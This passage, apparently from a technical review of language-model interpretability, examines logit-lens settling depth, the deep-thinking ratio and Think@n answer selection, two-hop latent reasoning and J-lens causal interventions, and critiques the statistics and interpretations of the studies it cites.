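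Studies that remove layers from a model suggest that different tasks need different layers. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that shallow layers matter most for retrieving information and for the probability a model assigns to text, while middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning. It also found that this pattern depends heavily on the model and the measure of performance.

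Other researchers let a model skip or repeat layers separately for each input. In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025), models used early, middle and late layers more evenly on harder mathematics problems, especially an 8-billion-parameter model. A 2026 study with nearly the same title, *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, searched for layer sequences that produce the right answer. Accuracy generally rose with the number of layers run. The share of solvable problems that required skipping or repeating layers also generally rose with difficulty, but this partly follows from the study's design, because the normal sequence already solves more of the easy problems. An altered sequence also isn't necessarily longer, since skipping layers shortens it.

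More steps do not always make an answer readable later, either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tracked the facts a model must link to answer multi-hop questions. At the last token, the final answer often became readable at an earlier layer as the number of hops increased, sometimes before the intermediate facts were readable at their own positions. However, *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) found that in models for tabular data, predictions stabilise later on average for harder tasks.

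A classifier could detect a problem's difficulty from a model's internal vectors even if every problem used the same layers in the same way. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) took the vectors from a single layer, three-quarters of the way through each model, and measured how many directions they spread over during an answer. This measure separated the easiest from the hardest MATH problems with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96.

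Averaging over tokens explains some of the remaining disagreement. Suppose 5% of the tokens in an easy solution and 8% of those in a hard one are difficult, and difficult tokens settle ten layers later than the rest. The two averages then differ by only 0.3 of a layer, which rounding to whole layers would usually hide. Individual tokens can differ much more. In the three-token answers that Gupta and colleagues studied, the first and last tokens settled about 15 layers apart.

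Curth and colleagues suspect that Hu and colleagues found no effect because of such averaging and a loose definition of difficulty. That can't be the whole reason, because results for pretrained models were still mixed when Curth and colleagues applied the earlier studies' measures of what each layer adds to the residual stream to only the last position of their own stories. A measure that counts late-settling tokens, such as the deep-thinking ratio, avoids some of the dilution from averaging but still depends on when a prediction becomes readable.

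## Late-settling tokens as a measure of reasoning effort

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer, but the length of a chain is an unreliable measure of effort because long chains often end in wrong answers. Chen and colleagues therefore propose measuring effort by the share of tokens in an answer whose predictions settle only in the last layers. They call this share the deep-thinking ratio (DTR) and report that answers with a higher ratio are more often correct.

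### Computing the ratio

The calculation applies the first-crossing rule, with a JSD threshold of 0.5, to the logit-lens readings of every token that the model generated. Token $t$ counts as deep-thinking if its settling depth $c_t$ is at or after 85% of the model's $L$ layers, and DTR is the share of such tokens among all $T$ tokens of the answer:

$$\mathrm{DTR} = \frac{\big|\{\,t : c_t \ge \lceil 0.85\,L \rceil\,\}\big|}{T}$$

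If 30 of an answer's 200 tokens settle that late, its DTR is 15%.

Chen and colleagues show two answers by GPT-OSS-120B to the same geometry problem from the 2025 AIME contest. The correct answer has 3,725 tokens and a DTR of 19.0%, while the wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a DTR of 13.9%. In the wrong answer, the model repeatedly corrects its coordinates and ends with a guess.

These figures imply about 710 late-settling tokens in the correct answer and about 3,850 in the wrong one. If each late-settling token were a unit of effort, the wrong answer would have taken more than five times as much effort as the correct one. DTR measures the proportion of tokens that settle late, not total effort.

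The researchers chose the threshold and the depth fraction from a trial with GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A threshold of 0.25 gave a flatter relationship with accuracy than 0.5 or 0.75. The relationship stayed positive for every depth fraction from 0.8 to 0.95. GPQA-Diamond is also one of the benchmarks in the main test, so the researchers evaluated the settings partly on the data they had used to choose them.

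The paper states that a lower depth fraction reduces the ratio, which is the reverse of what its definition implies. This is probably a slip, because the paper also describes fractions of 0.9 and 0.95 as overly restrictive. But if the plotted ratios fall as the fraction falls, the labels or the code must differ from the published formula.

The choice of distance affects the results much more. These are the correlations between DTR and accuracy for GPT-OSS-120B at its medium reasoning level on two mathematics contests, AIME and HMMT.

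| Distance from the final layer | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| JSD | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| Cosine distance between residual vectors | 0.633 | 0.172 |
| KL divergence | −0.698 | 0.409 |

Using the same threshold of 0.5 for every distance measure may account for some of the differences. But the correlation shrinks or changes sign depending on the measure, so it can't simply reflect how much the late layers revise the prediction.

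### The correlation with accuracy

The main test covers eight model settings and four benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. The models are from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, and some settings are the same GPT-OSS model at different reasoning levels. In each setting, the model answered every question 25 times. For each of the 32 combinations of setting and benchmark, Chen and colleagues divided the answers into five bins by DTR and correlated the bins' DTR with their accuracy.

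The correlation averaged 0.683 and was negative in two of the 32 combinations. Answer length had an average correlation of −0.594, so longer answers tended to be less accurate. The best confidence measure, self-certainty, had an average correlation of 0.605. Self-certainty is higher the further the model's output distribution is from giving every token the same probability.

Each of these correlations is computed from only five points, so it must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Even the 0.869 on AIME 2025 falls just short.

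The consistency of the sign is better evidence. If DTR had no connection with accuracy and the 32 results were independent, 30 or more of them would be positive only about once in eight million tries. However, the results aren't independent, because they share questions and models. A confounding factor that acts the same way everywhere, such as length, would also make the sign consistent.

Binning can make a weak relationship look strong. Suppose the accuracy in five equally large, evenly spaced bins is 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82%. The correlation across the bins is then 1, but across individual answers, the correlation between an answer's bin and whether it is right is only 0.035. A high correlation across bins therefore doesn't mean that one can use DTR to tell whether a particular answer is correct.

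The lead over simpler measures is also modest. Reversed length, which scores shorter answers higher, has an average correlation of 0.594 with accuracy and doesn't require looking inside the model. Chen and colleagues dismiss it as a statistical adjustment that captures no principled notion of effort. That is a fair objection to length as a theory of effort, but it doesn't affect which measure predicts accuracy better.

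### Easy questions and good answers

The correlation may also be misleading if the bins pool answers to different questions. Suppose answers to an easy question have a DTR of about 20% and are right 95% of the time, while answers to a hard question have a DTR of about 14% and are right 40% of the time. Suppose also that within each question, right and wrong answers have the same DTR. Sorting all the answers together would still put the easy question's answers in the top bins and give a strong positive correlation. That correlation would reflect how easy each question is for the model, and DTR would not help identify which answers are well reasoned.

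This scenario is plausible because hard questions tend to get longer answers and more wrong answers. Ranking the 25 answers within each question before combining the bins across questions would remove the problem.

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), a study of how models' internal states change during reasoning, reports a correlation of −0.741 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on competitive programming problems. After a correction for the logarithm of answer length, the correlation was +0.479. On the MATH problems, the same correction changed the correlation from −0.572 to a weak +0.176. The study doesn't measure DTR, but its results show why any such correlation should be controlled for length before it is interpreted.

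### Think@n

Chen and colleagues also used DTR to choose among several answers to the same question, which avoids the pooling problem. The usual method is to generate many answers and take a majority vote, which is accurate but takes a lot of compute. Their method, Think@n, generates the first 50 tokens of 48 answers and computes the DTR of each opening. It then completes the 24 answers with the highest ratio and takes a majority vote among those.

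The table compares a vote among all 48 answers with votes among 24, chosen by self-certainty or by DTR. The last two columns give the average number of tokens per question, in thousands.

| Model and benchmark | All 48 | Self-certainty | Think@n | Tokens, all 48 | Tokens, Think@n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 87.3% | 94.7% | 307.6 | 155.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 93.3% | 235.1 | 121.3 |
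| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 80.0% | 78.0% | 80.0% | 355.6 | 181.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 73.8% | 76.0% | 74.7% | 93.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 1,073.1 | 537.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 950.1 | 482.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% | 1,275.7 | 641.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 67.8% | 68.2% | 69.7% | 410.6 | 206.8 |

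Think@n matched or beat the full vote in all eight cases. It also beat the self-certainty selection in seven, losing only with GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA-Diamond. Voting among the shortest half of the answers tied with Think@n once and was otherwise less accurate. This is the best evidence that DTR is informative when comparing answers to the same question.

The differences are small, however. Each of the mathematics contests has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and Think@n never led the full vote by more than about one problem on any of them. The paper also reports two accuracies for the full vote by GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, 92.7% in one table and 90.0% in another, with the same amount of compute. This 2.7-point gap is larger than Think@n's 2.0-point lead in the first table.

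Think@n halves the number of tokens generated because it completes only 24 of 48 answers. It generates 50 tokens for each of the 24 it abandons, which adds only 1,200 tokens. Choosing 24 answers at random would reduce the total about as much, so DTR has little to do with the reduction. The natural baseline is therefore a vote among 24 random answers, but the comparison includes only votes among the shortest, the longest and the most self-certain answers.

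Ren, Rosenfeld and Thompson analyse what such a selection has to achieve. In *Early Signals, Strong Decisions* (Ren, Rosenfeld and Thompson, 2026), each answer adds $\mu$ on average to the lead of the correct answer over the most popular wrong one, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If $M$ answers vote, the probability that the vote is right is approximately

$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{M}\,\mu/\sigma\big)$$

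where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. Halving $M$ divides the term in brackets by $\sqrt{2}$, so the selection has to raise $\mu/\sigma$ by 41% to make up for the lost votes. For example, with $\mu/\sigma = 0.2$, a vote among 48 is right about 92% of the time and a vote among a random 24 about 84%. If $\mu$ is far from zero, the vote is so lopsided that neither the selection nor the number of votes changes much. A method like Think@n can thus help or hurt only on the few questions where the vote is close.

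### What fifty tokens can reveal

The first 50 tokens are an odd place to measure reasoning effort, because in both printed answers to the geometry problem they mostly restate the question. A DTR estimated from 50 tokens is also imprecise. If an answer's true DTR is 19% and its tokens settle early or late independently of one another, the estimate has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, slightly more than the difference in DTR between the correct and the wrong answer.

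Chen and colleagues tried longer openings on AIME 2025. Accuracy was 94.7% with 50 tokens, 92.0 to 92.7% with 100 to 2,000 tokens, and 94.0% with the complete answers. These results all lie within one contest problem of each other, so they don't show that the length of the opening matters, though more text should give a better estimate and a better selection if DTR measures the quality of the reasoning.

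Ren and colleagues tested several measures of confidence on Qwen3-8B and a 4-billion-parameter Llama model, again to decide which answers to complete, and found almost no signal in the first 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The signal grew slowly after that, so they used openings of about 4,000 tokens. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, scoring openings that made up 22% of the text raised accuracy by 0.91 percentage points, about half of the 1.71 points gained by scoring the full answers. They didn't test DTR, so settling depth may still be informative earlier than confidence is. But their result makes Think@n's success with 50 tokens more surprising and a replication more valuable.

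The evaluation of Think@n also omits the strongest confidence-based filters. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu et al., 2026) presents one of these, DeepConf, which discards weak answers during or after generation. It reached up to 99.9% accuracy on AIME 2025 and used up to 84.7% fewer tokens than completing every answer. Those results start from 512 answers per question and Think@n's from 48, so they aren't directly comparable.

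### More reasoning, lower ratio

GPT-OSS models have low, medium and high reasoning levels, which users set in the instructions without changing the weights. On AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate at higher levels but had a lower DTR. Within a single level, however, a higher DTR tends to go with better answers.

Their explanation is that higher levels move computation from depth to length. The model writes out more steps, so each token needs less revision across the layers. Longer answers also increase DTR's denominator. They conclude that DTR might not be comparable between models or between modes of the same model.

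A longer answer with the same mix of tokens has the same DTR, so if the ratio falls, the additional tokens must settle late less often. Suppose an answer at the low effort level has 1,000 tokens, of which 200 settle late. At the high level, the model adds 3,000 tokens, of which 360 settle late. The ratio falls from 20% to 14%, while the number of late-settling tokens rises from 200 to 560.

When users tell the model to think harder, it generates more tokens, runs its layers more often and solves more problems, yet its DTR goes down. This is hard to reconcile with calling DTR a measure of reasoning effort. The result does fit the effective-depth findings of Hu and colleagues, which suggest that reasoning models improve by writing more steps, an increase that a per-token ratio doesn't capture.

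### Why better answers might have more late-settling tokens

Chen and colleagues associate a high DTR with success, although it might be expected to show that the model is struggling if late settling marks a hard token. The two ideas are compatible because the difficulty of a token differs from the difficulty of a question. Some attempts at the same problem consist largely of calculations, and others of false starts and repeated checks. A direct solution may have a higher share of hard tokens because it contains little besides calculation.

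Good answers may therefore have more content per token. In the GPT-OSS-120B example that motivated the measure, late-settling tokens included those after "+" or "=". An answer consisting mostly of equations would then score higher than one consisting mostly of discussion about which equations to try, even if no single prediction took more work.

Filler in the bad answers would have the same effect. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), which studies reasoning in different languages, found that models with longer reasoning also repeated themselves more. In that study, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model repeated itself most on the tasks where it performed worst, and many of its long answers were stuck in loops. If repeated phrases settle early, they lower DTR. In the geometry example, adding about 1,370 early-settling filler tokens to the correct answer would lower its ratio to the wrong answer's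 13.9% without changing any step of the solution.

Filler may not settle early. GPT-2 needed nearly all its layers to copy "plasma" from the previous sentence. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026), a study of the size of internal vectors, found that the tokens with the strongest activations at layer 20 of the model it examined were mostly content words, but at layer 30 they were mostly words that organise the argument and direct its next step. A large vector isn't the same as a late-settling prediction, but this result suggests that the late layers are not reserved for numbers and technical terms.

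Length alone could also produce the correlation. A model that is failing to find a solution may write a longer answer, and the ratio may fall as a text goes on, for instance because names and numbers become easier to predict after they first appear. DTR would then be a proxy for length. A useful test would be to change the length without making the answers worse. *S³* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to do this by combining the weights of a reasoning model with those of an ordinary one. The combined models wrote 27.4% fewer tokens on average, while their accuracy rose by one percentage point. Measuring their DTR would show whether shortening the text is enough to raise the ratio.

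Another possible explanation is that a high DTR partly reflects a high share of confident tokens, because an uncertain prediction can settle earlier than a confident one under a JSD threshold. Ren and colleagues list DTR among measures of internal confidence. DTR could contain much of the same information as self-certainty, although the two can't be identical, since they selected different answers in the Think@n test.

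Each explanation predicts that the gap between right and wrong answers will disappear under a different control. All the comparisons should use answers to the same question.

| Explanation | Comparison that would remove the gap |
|---|---|
| More content per token | Only tokens of the same kind, such as digits after an equals sign |
| Less filler | Answers from which repeated passages have been cut |
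| Shorter text | Answers of about the same length |
| More confident tokens | Tokens with about the same final probability |

If a gap remained under all four controls, that would be good reason to think the late layers do more useful computation in correct answers. A single average over the whole answer can't distinguish this from the other explanations.

### Later uses

Other researchers have since adopted the measure or the idea behind it. The closest reuse is in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026), which kept the threshold of 0.5 and the fraction of 0.85 but required the prediction to stay settled through all later layers. Yauw, Kou and Yang used mathematics, programming, logic and commonsense questions to test three smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning.

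Yauw and colleagues say DTR marks too many tokens to be informative on its own, so they combined it with a search for tokens whose internal vectors are unusually strongly related to the correct answer. On average, 82% of these tokens also settled late. Yauw and colleagues treat this as decisive evidence that the tokens most relevant to the answer require deep computation.

That conclusion depends on how many of the other tokens settle late. If 80% of all tokens do, a random selection would overlap by 80% too. The table of overlaps doesn't give the share of all tokens that settle late, but the complaint that DTR marks too many tokens suggests that it is high. Requiring a prediction to stay settled also tends to raise this share.

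The study also does not repeat the test against accuracy. It compares "Genuine" with "Lucky" solutions, but the 14-billion-parameter model answered all 120 problems in its "Lucky" group correctly in all three attempts. The study classed them as "Lucky" because the selected tokens differed between attempts.

Ma and colleagues cite the original paper to support the claim that reasoning takes place in the late layers, so they measure attention only in the last four layers of Qwen3-4B. They don't compute DTR. The evidence doesn't establish that reasoning takes place in the late layers, because a prediction can become readable there after earlier layers have done most of the computation.

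*GDTR*, by Cho, Kang and colleagues, applies the idea to Evo 2 7B, a model trained on genomes. It measures the first layer at which the vector for each nucleotide (a letter of the DNA sequence) stabilises relative to the final layer's vector. Splice sites, where cells cut non-coding stretches out of a gene's transcript, settled about two layers earlier than the surrounding sequence, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen splice site would settle earlier than a randomly chosen nucleotide from the comparison group about 62% of the time.

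Many splice sites begin with the letters GT. When Cho and colleagues edited these letters, the prediction for the site settled later, as expected if a familiar pattern is easy to recognise. Shuffling the surrounding sequence while keeping the GT made it settle 3.18 layers earlier. The researchers interpret this as showing that detecting the pattern is separate from integrating it with its context. Shuffling destroys the context that helps to identify a real splice site, so the prediction probably settled earlier because the model had less information to use, not because the site was easier to identify.

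## What lens readings show about a model's reasoning

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and retrieve the fact that a spider has eight legs. A lens may show "spider" in the middle layers and "8" near the output. Concluding from these readings that the model reasoned in those two steps involves three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

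| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Spider" is readable at a middle layer | It ranks much lower at that layer in similar prompts that have nothing to do with spiders |
| The model uses "spider" to get its answer | Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changes the answer to "6", and an unrelated change of the same size does not |
| The steps are visible | Changing "spider" works at earlier layers than changing "8", and the lens shows every step that affects the answer |

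Researchers knew before the logit lens existed that information can be readable in a model's internal vectors without the model using it. Between 2016 and 2019, they trained many small classifiers to detect features such as grammatical categories in the vectors of neural networks. Barez and colleagues credit this work with showing how much information the vectors contain, but warn that its presence alone proves little. Settling depth measures the layer at which the final answer becomes readable, so any conclusion about what information the model uses, or about its intermediate steps, has to come from other experiments.

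### Two-hop questions

A two-hop question combines two facts that share a bridge entity. "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires the model to get from the song to John Lennon, the bridge, and from him to Yoko Ono. The bridge is in neither the question nor the answer, so if it appears in a lens reading, that reading is more than a copy of the input or an early form of the output.

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) measured recall of the bridge by applying the unembedding at the end of the bridge's description. After a description of Stevie Wonder, for example, the score is the log probability of the first token of his name. A high score shows that the name is readable at that point, but not that the model's answer depends on it. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) examined two positions, the end of "Imagine" and the end of the whole prompt. The title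 refers to a suspected cause of wrong answers, which is that the model identifies the bridge so late that few layers remain for the second fact.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested whether training a model to make the bridge readable helps it answer two-hop questions. The paper added a training loss that rewarded the model when the logit lens showed the bridge at the end of the bridge's description. Accuracy on two-hop questions without written reasoning did not improve. However, the extra loss was unstable, so the training may not have made the bridge reliably readable.

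*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained models on chains of up to four facts, such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of the instructor of" followed by a name. Trained classifiers consistently found all the people in the chain only at the last token, just before the answer. They found the people nearest the given name in shallower layers and the others in deeper ones, and the model relied on this information for its output. The token at which to apply a lens therefore depends on word order. In the "Imagine" example, a bridge can appear in the middle of the prompt, but here the name comes at the end, so no earlier token can contain the bridges.

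Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests whether large models use the bridge. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens, which is built from average derivatives, to find a direction for each word in the residual stream. In the spider prompt, they swapped the vector's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions at every position, and the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, each time replacing the bridge with a random entity from the same category. The new bridge's answer came first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

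A swap can fail even when the model uses the bridge, because the lens's direction may only roughly match the one the model uses. Swaps along logit-lens and tuned-lens directions failed more often than J-lens swaps in all three models. Studies of settling depth mostly use the logit lens and tuned lens, so the causal evidence for the readings they rely on is weaker than for J-lens readings.

In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda considers a simpler explanation of the swaps. In "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", champagne might evoke a general Frenchness, which the model combines with the idea of a capital to get "Paris" in a single step. Swapping out the bridge, "France", would then work only because France and Paris share that Frenchness. If so, swapping the answer, "Paris", should work at the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap took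 effect about 17% earlier than the answer swap, which supports the view that the model takes two steps. But in a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective for some of the prompts Nanda looked at, so the single-step explanation may still hold for some questions or models.

### A readable bridge and a failed second step

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts, each linking two entities by a relation. The training data contained every individual fact but used only some of them in two-hop questions. By layer 5, the logit lens clearly showed the bridge entity, which connects the two facts, at the position of the first relation. In later layers, the final answer rose in the lens readings at the position of the second relation.

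To test whether the model used the bridge entity, Zhang and colleagues replaced its layer-5 vector with one for the same entity, taken from a different fact. If the model represents the entity in the same way in both contexts, the answer should stay the same. Early in training it rarely did, even though the model had soon memorised its two-hop training questions and answered them almost perfectly. The answer began to stay the same later, as the model's accuracy on new two-hop questions rose. Replacing the vector with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model did depend on the vector's contents.

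However, accuracy stayed near chance on questions whose second fact had appeared in training only on its own, even though the model had learned that fact and formed the bridge. A transformer's vector at one position can't depend on later tokens, so the bridge reading at the first relation is the same whichever second relation follows. The same reading can therefore precede a correct answer or a failure, depending on the second relation.

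Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to what the upper layers learn. When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers have already retrieved the answer, so the upper layers only have to convert it into output. They are therefore not trained to look up that fact from a bridge. A linear map predicted the final vector from the layer-5 vector almost perfectly for single facts, but clearly less well for two-hop questions. The researchers also built a model that ran the same four layers twice, so that the second pass could use the facts stored for the first. This model generalised to all kinds of new question.

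The linear map is also relevant to settling depth. For single facts, the answer was essentially present at layer 5, and the remaining three layers mostly changed its form. If the logit lens can't decode the earlier form, the answer will appear to settle in layers that do no retrieval.

### Information the model uses in another form

In large models, a word can also be readable without affecting the model's current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language such as Spanish and swapped the J-lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked the model to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish despite the swap. Across eight passages, the name of the language was about equally readable in both kinds of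 task.

To continue a passage in Spanish, the model must use the fact that it is Spanish, but it doesn't seem to use the representation of that fact that the lens reads. A lens reading can therefore show what information the model uses without showing which representation of it the model computes with.

In another test, the model used information that the J-lens did not show. The model read text broken into lines of similar length and continued it, breaking its own lines at about the right column. This requires some record of how many characters a line has, but the lens showed essentially no numbers across eleven passages. When asked for the length of a line in one passage, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions. Replacing every number in the forties with the matching one in the sixties changed the answer to "65", but the same replacement had no effect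 on where the model broke its lines.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the lens reads a format the model uses for reporting and for flexible reasoning, and that routine processing bypasses it. They say they can't predict which tasks will use that format. A word's absence from a lens reading is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't computed it.

### Answers formed before they are written

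Reasoning models write out their steps, but they may compute the answer before they write it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested this in eleven languages on three Qwen-based models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. The problems came from a translated set of school mathematics questions and the AIME contests. The researchers cut off each written solution at various points and made the model answer immediately.

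Their latent reasoning score counts correct answers only to the extent that the answer isn't already written in the visible part of the solution:

$$\mathrm{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\big(1 - g(r)\big)\,dr$$

Here $r$ is the share of the solution that remains visible, $a(r)$ is the accuracy at that cut-off, and $g(r)$ is the share of correctly answered problems for which the visible part already contains the answer. The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy is the average over all cut-off points.

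| Language and problems | Average accuracy | Latent reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| English, school | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Swahili, school | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| English, contest | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Swahili, contest | 0.01 | 0.00 |

On school problems, the model often had the right answer before writing it, but on contest problems it hardly ever did. This limits what a lens can show about hard problems, because no lens on the model's layers can be expected to reveal an answer the model can't yet produce when forced to. In those cases, most of the reasoning has to take place over many generated tokens.

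The score overstates hidden reasoning, because a partial solution can contain nearly all the work without the answer. For example, if the visible part ends by noting that a customer paid 50 dollars for goods worth 48, the model only has to subtract. The clearest evidence comes from answers given before any written reasoning, which were correct in about a fifth of single attempts at the school problems in English, French and Chinese.

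Some of these answers were memorised. Liu and colleagues took the questions that a model had answered correctly without written steps in at least one of ten tries, and changed one number in each. In English, the largest model still gave the old answer to 32% of the edited questions at least once in ten tries, partly because the old answer was still correct for about a tenth of the edited questions across the dataset. When the researchers instead rephrased the questions without changing their meaning, the model still solved 81%, so simple recall of the wording can't explain most of the early answers.

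They then applied the logit lens and tracked the rank of the correct answer's first token through the layers. For any one model, the curves looked much the same in all eleven languages, from which they conclude that the languages share a largely common internal mechanism. But the model was twice as accurate in English as in Swahili on the school problems, so the curves must not capture whatever causes that gap. A simpler explanation for the similarity could be that the model expects a number in every language. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so for the answer 18, the lens tracks only "1". All ten digits are likely to rise in the ranking once the model expects a number, whether or not it has solved the problem. Comparing the correct digit's rank with those of the other nine would show whether the model knows which number to give or only expects a number.

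Another model, Nemotron-32B, which NVIDIA trained with reinforcement learning, often wrote the correct answer within the first 20% of its steps and then kept writing. Its average accuracy on the English school problems was 0.88, but its latent reasoning score was only 0.11. In solutions like these, an average settling depth or a deep-thinking ratio mostly describes text written after the model had found the answer.

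### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Some models replace written reasoning steps with vectors that they feed back into themselves. The CODI method trains a model to do this for a fixed number of steps. Lenses seem well suited to such models because there is no text to read, but these vectors are unlike the ones that lenses normally decode.

In a CODI version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters and six hidden steps, two methods give different results for which steps contain the answer. The final answer is most readable with a tuned lens at steps 2 and 4, but a classifier trained to tell final answers from intermediate results responds most strongly at steps 3 and 5. The lens works on the hidden steps it was trained on but fails on the model's ordinary vectors, so it has not learned a general translation from vectors to words.

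With most of the lenses, the word "Therefore" appears only after step 3 and becomes more frequent up to step 6, as if the model were drawing a conclusion. But a lens trained only on step 5 also produces "Therefore" at steps 1 and 3, which suggests that training biased the lens towards the word. Replacing the last two hidden vectors with random ones doesn't lower accuracy, so the model's answer doesn't depend on whatever "Therefore" represents at those steps.

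### Why late layers may change an easy prediction

A late change in the prediction can come from an instruction rather than the difficulty of the question. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is", and told it not to use that word. For 903 of the prompts, the model gave the obvious word a probability of at least 80% without the instruction. With the instruction, its most likely answer still contained the forbidden word on nearly half of these.

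The model has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The logit lens showed almost no probability for the forbidden word before layer 22. When the model disobeyed, the probability kept rising through the final layer, where it averaged 0.86 for these prompts. When the model obeyed, the probability peaked near layer 25 and fell to 0.22 at the output.

Rana also put the vector from a run without the instruction into a run with it, at the position of the answer. In the cases where the model obeyed, doing this after layer 24 or 25 raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07. Doing it after layer 26 raised it by 0.24. So the last two layers can carry out most of the suppression by themselves, using the instruction stored at earlier positions. (The effect after layer 27 was larger still, but this is true by construction, because that vector alone determines the output.)

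Rana did not measure settling depth, but if the forbidden word ranks first at its peak, another word can take over only in the last two layers. The prediction then settles almost at the output, even though the question itself is easy. Finding a different word may be harder than saying "Paris", but settling depth can't separate that effort from the suppression of "Paris". It also makes the answer that breaks the instruction look easier, because "Paris" settles as soon as it ranks first. The experiment covers one model, and the peak may come at a different layer in others.

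The forbidden word's early appearance may help the model avoid it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied a concept, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name a country that the sentence was not describing. When they removed the direction for the implied concept ("France" in this example) from the earlier layers in which the J-lens is readable, the model wrongly named that concept about five times as often. It could still name the concept when asked to. An early reading that later disappears can therefore be an input to the final decision rather than a rejected first guess.

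Putting an answer into the required form can also take up late layers. Gurnee and colleagues asked, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". Both the J-lens and the logit lens showed the English words "big" or "large" before the Chinese word. Swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to the word for "long", so the model used the English forms. It had found the opposite by the time the English words appeared, and the remaining delay came from having to answer in Chinese. The Roman numerals that delayed multiple-choice answers in Qwen are a similar case.

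The last layers may also adjust confidence. Gurnee and colleagues usually leave out the final layer when computing the J-lens for Sonnet 4.5, because it can make readings noisier. They suspect that this layer specialises in calibrating the next-token probabilities. If it does, it can delay settling without changing the top word. For example, if a layer gives "mat" a probability of 90% and the final layer lowers it to 50%, with the other words keeping their relative shares, the JSD between the two distributions is 0.15 bits. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, the prediction has settled before this adjustment, but with a threshold of 0.1 it settles only at the end. Only an extreme adjustment would exceed 0.5 bits in this way, such as a drop from 99% to 20%, which gives 0.57 bits. Ordinary changes in confidence are therefore unlikely to affect the deep-thinking ratio, which uses a threshold of 0.5,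 but they can delay settling under stricter rules.

### What a lens leaves out

A lens describes a vector by ranking single tokens, but many concepts have no token of their own. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts, the unspoken intermediate step was photosynthesis, and the J-lens showed only the fragment "phot". The concepts that the J-lens picks out account for at most a tenth of the variation in Sonnet 4.5's vectors. Much of the rest appears to represent information such as syntax and position in a document, which the model needs but does not need to put into words.

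A lens reading at one position also doesn't show computation done at other positions. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", models look up "basketball" at the word "Jordan", along with other facts such as "Chicago". Nanda points out that this happens before the model has any information that the question is about a sport. At the final "of", the model only has to fetch the right fact, so the settling depth there reflects only the fetching.

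A model may even choose a word several words before writing it. After the line "The soldier marched into the night,", Sonnet 4.5 planned to end the next line with "fight", and the J-lens showed that word before the model had started writing the line. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the plan had also determined the word before the rhyme. If the prediction of "fight" settles at an early layer when the model reaches the end of the line, that may be because the model chose the word several tokens before.

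Writing out its reasoning lets a model spread the work over more tokens. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. This harmed answers to school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. They interpret this to mean that written steps hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its vectors. A hard problem may thus become a long series of easy predictions, and no single token's settling depth would show how hard the problem was.

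### How far causal tests support the lens

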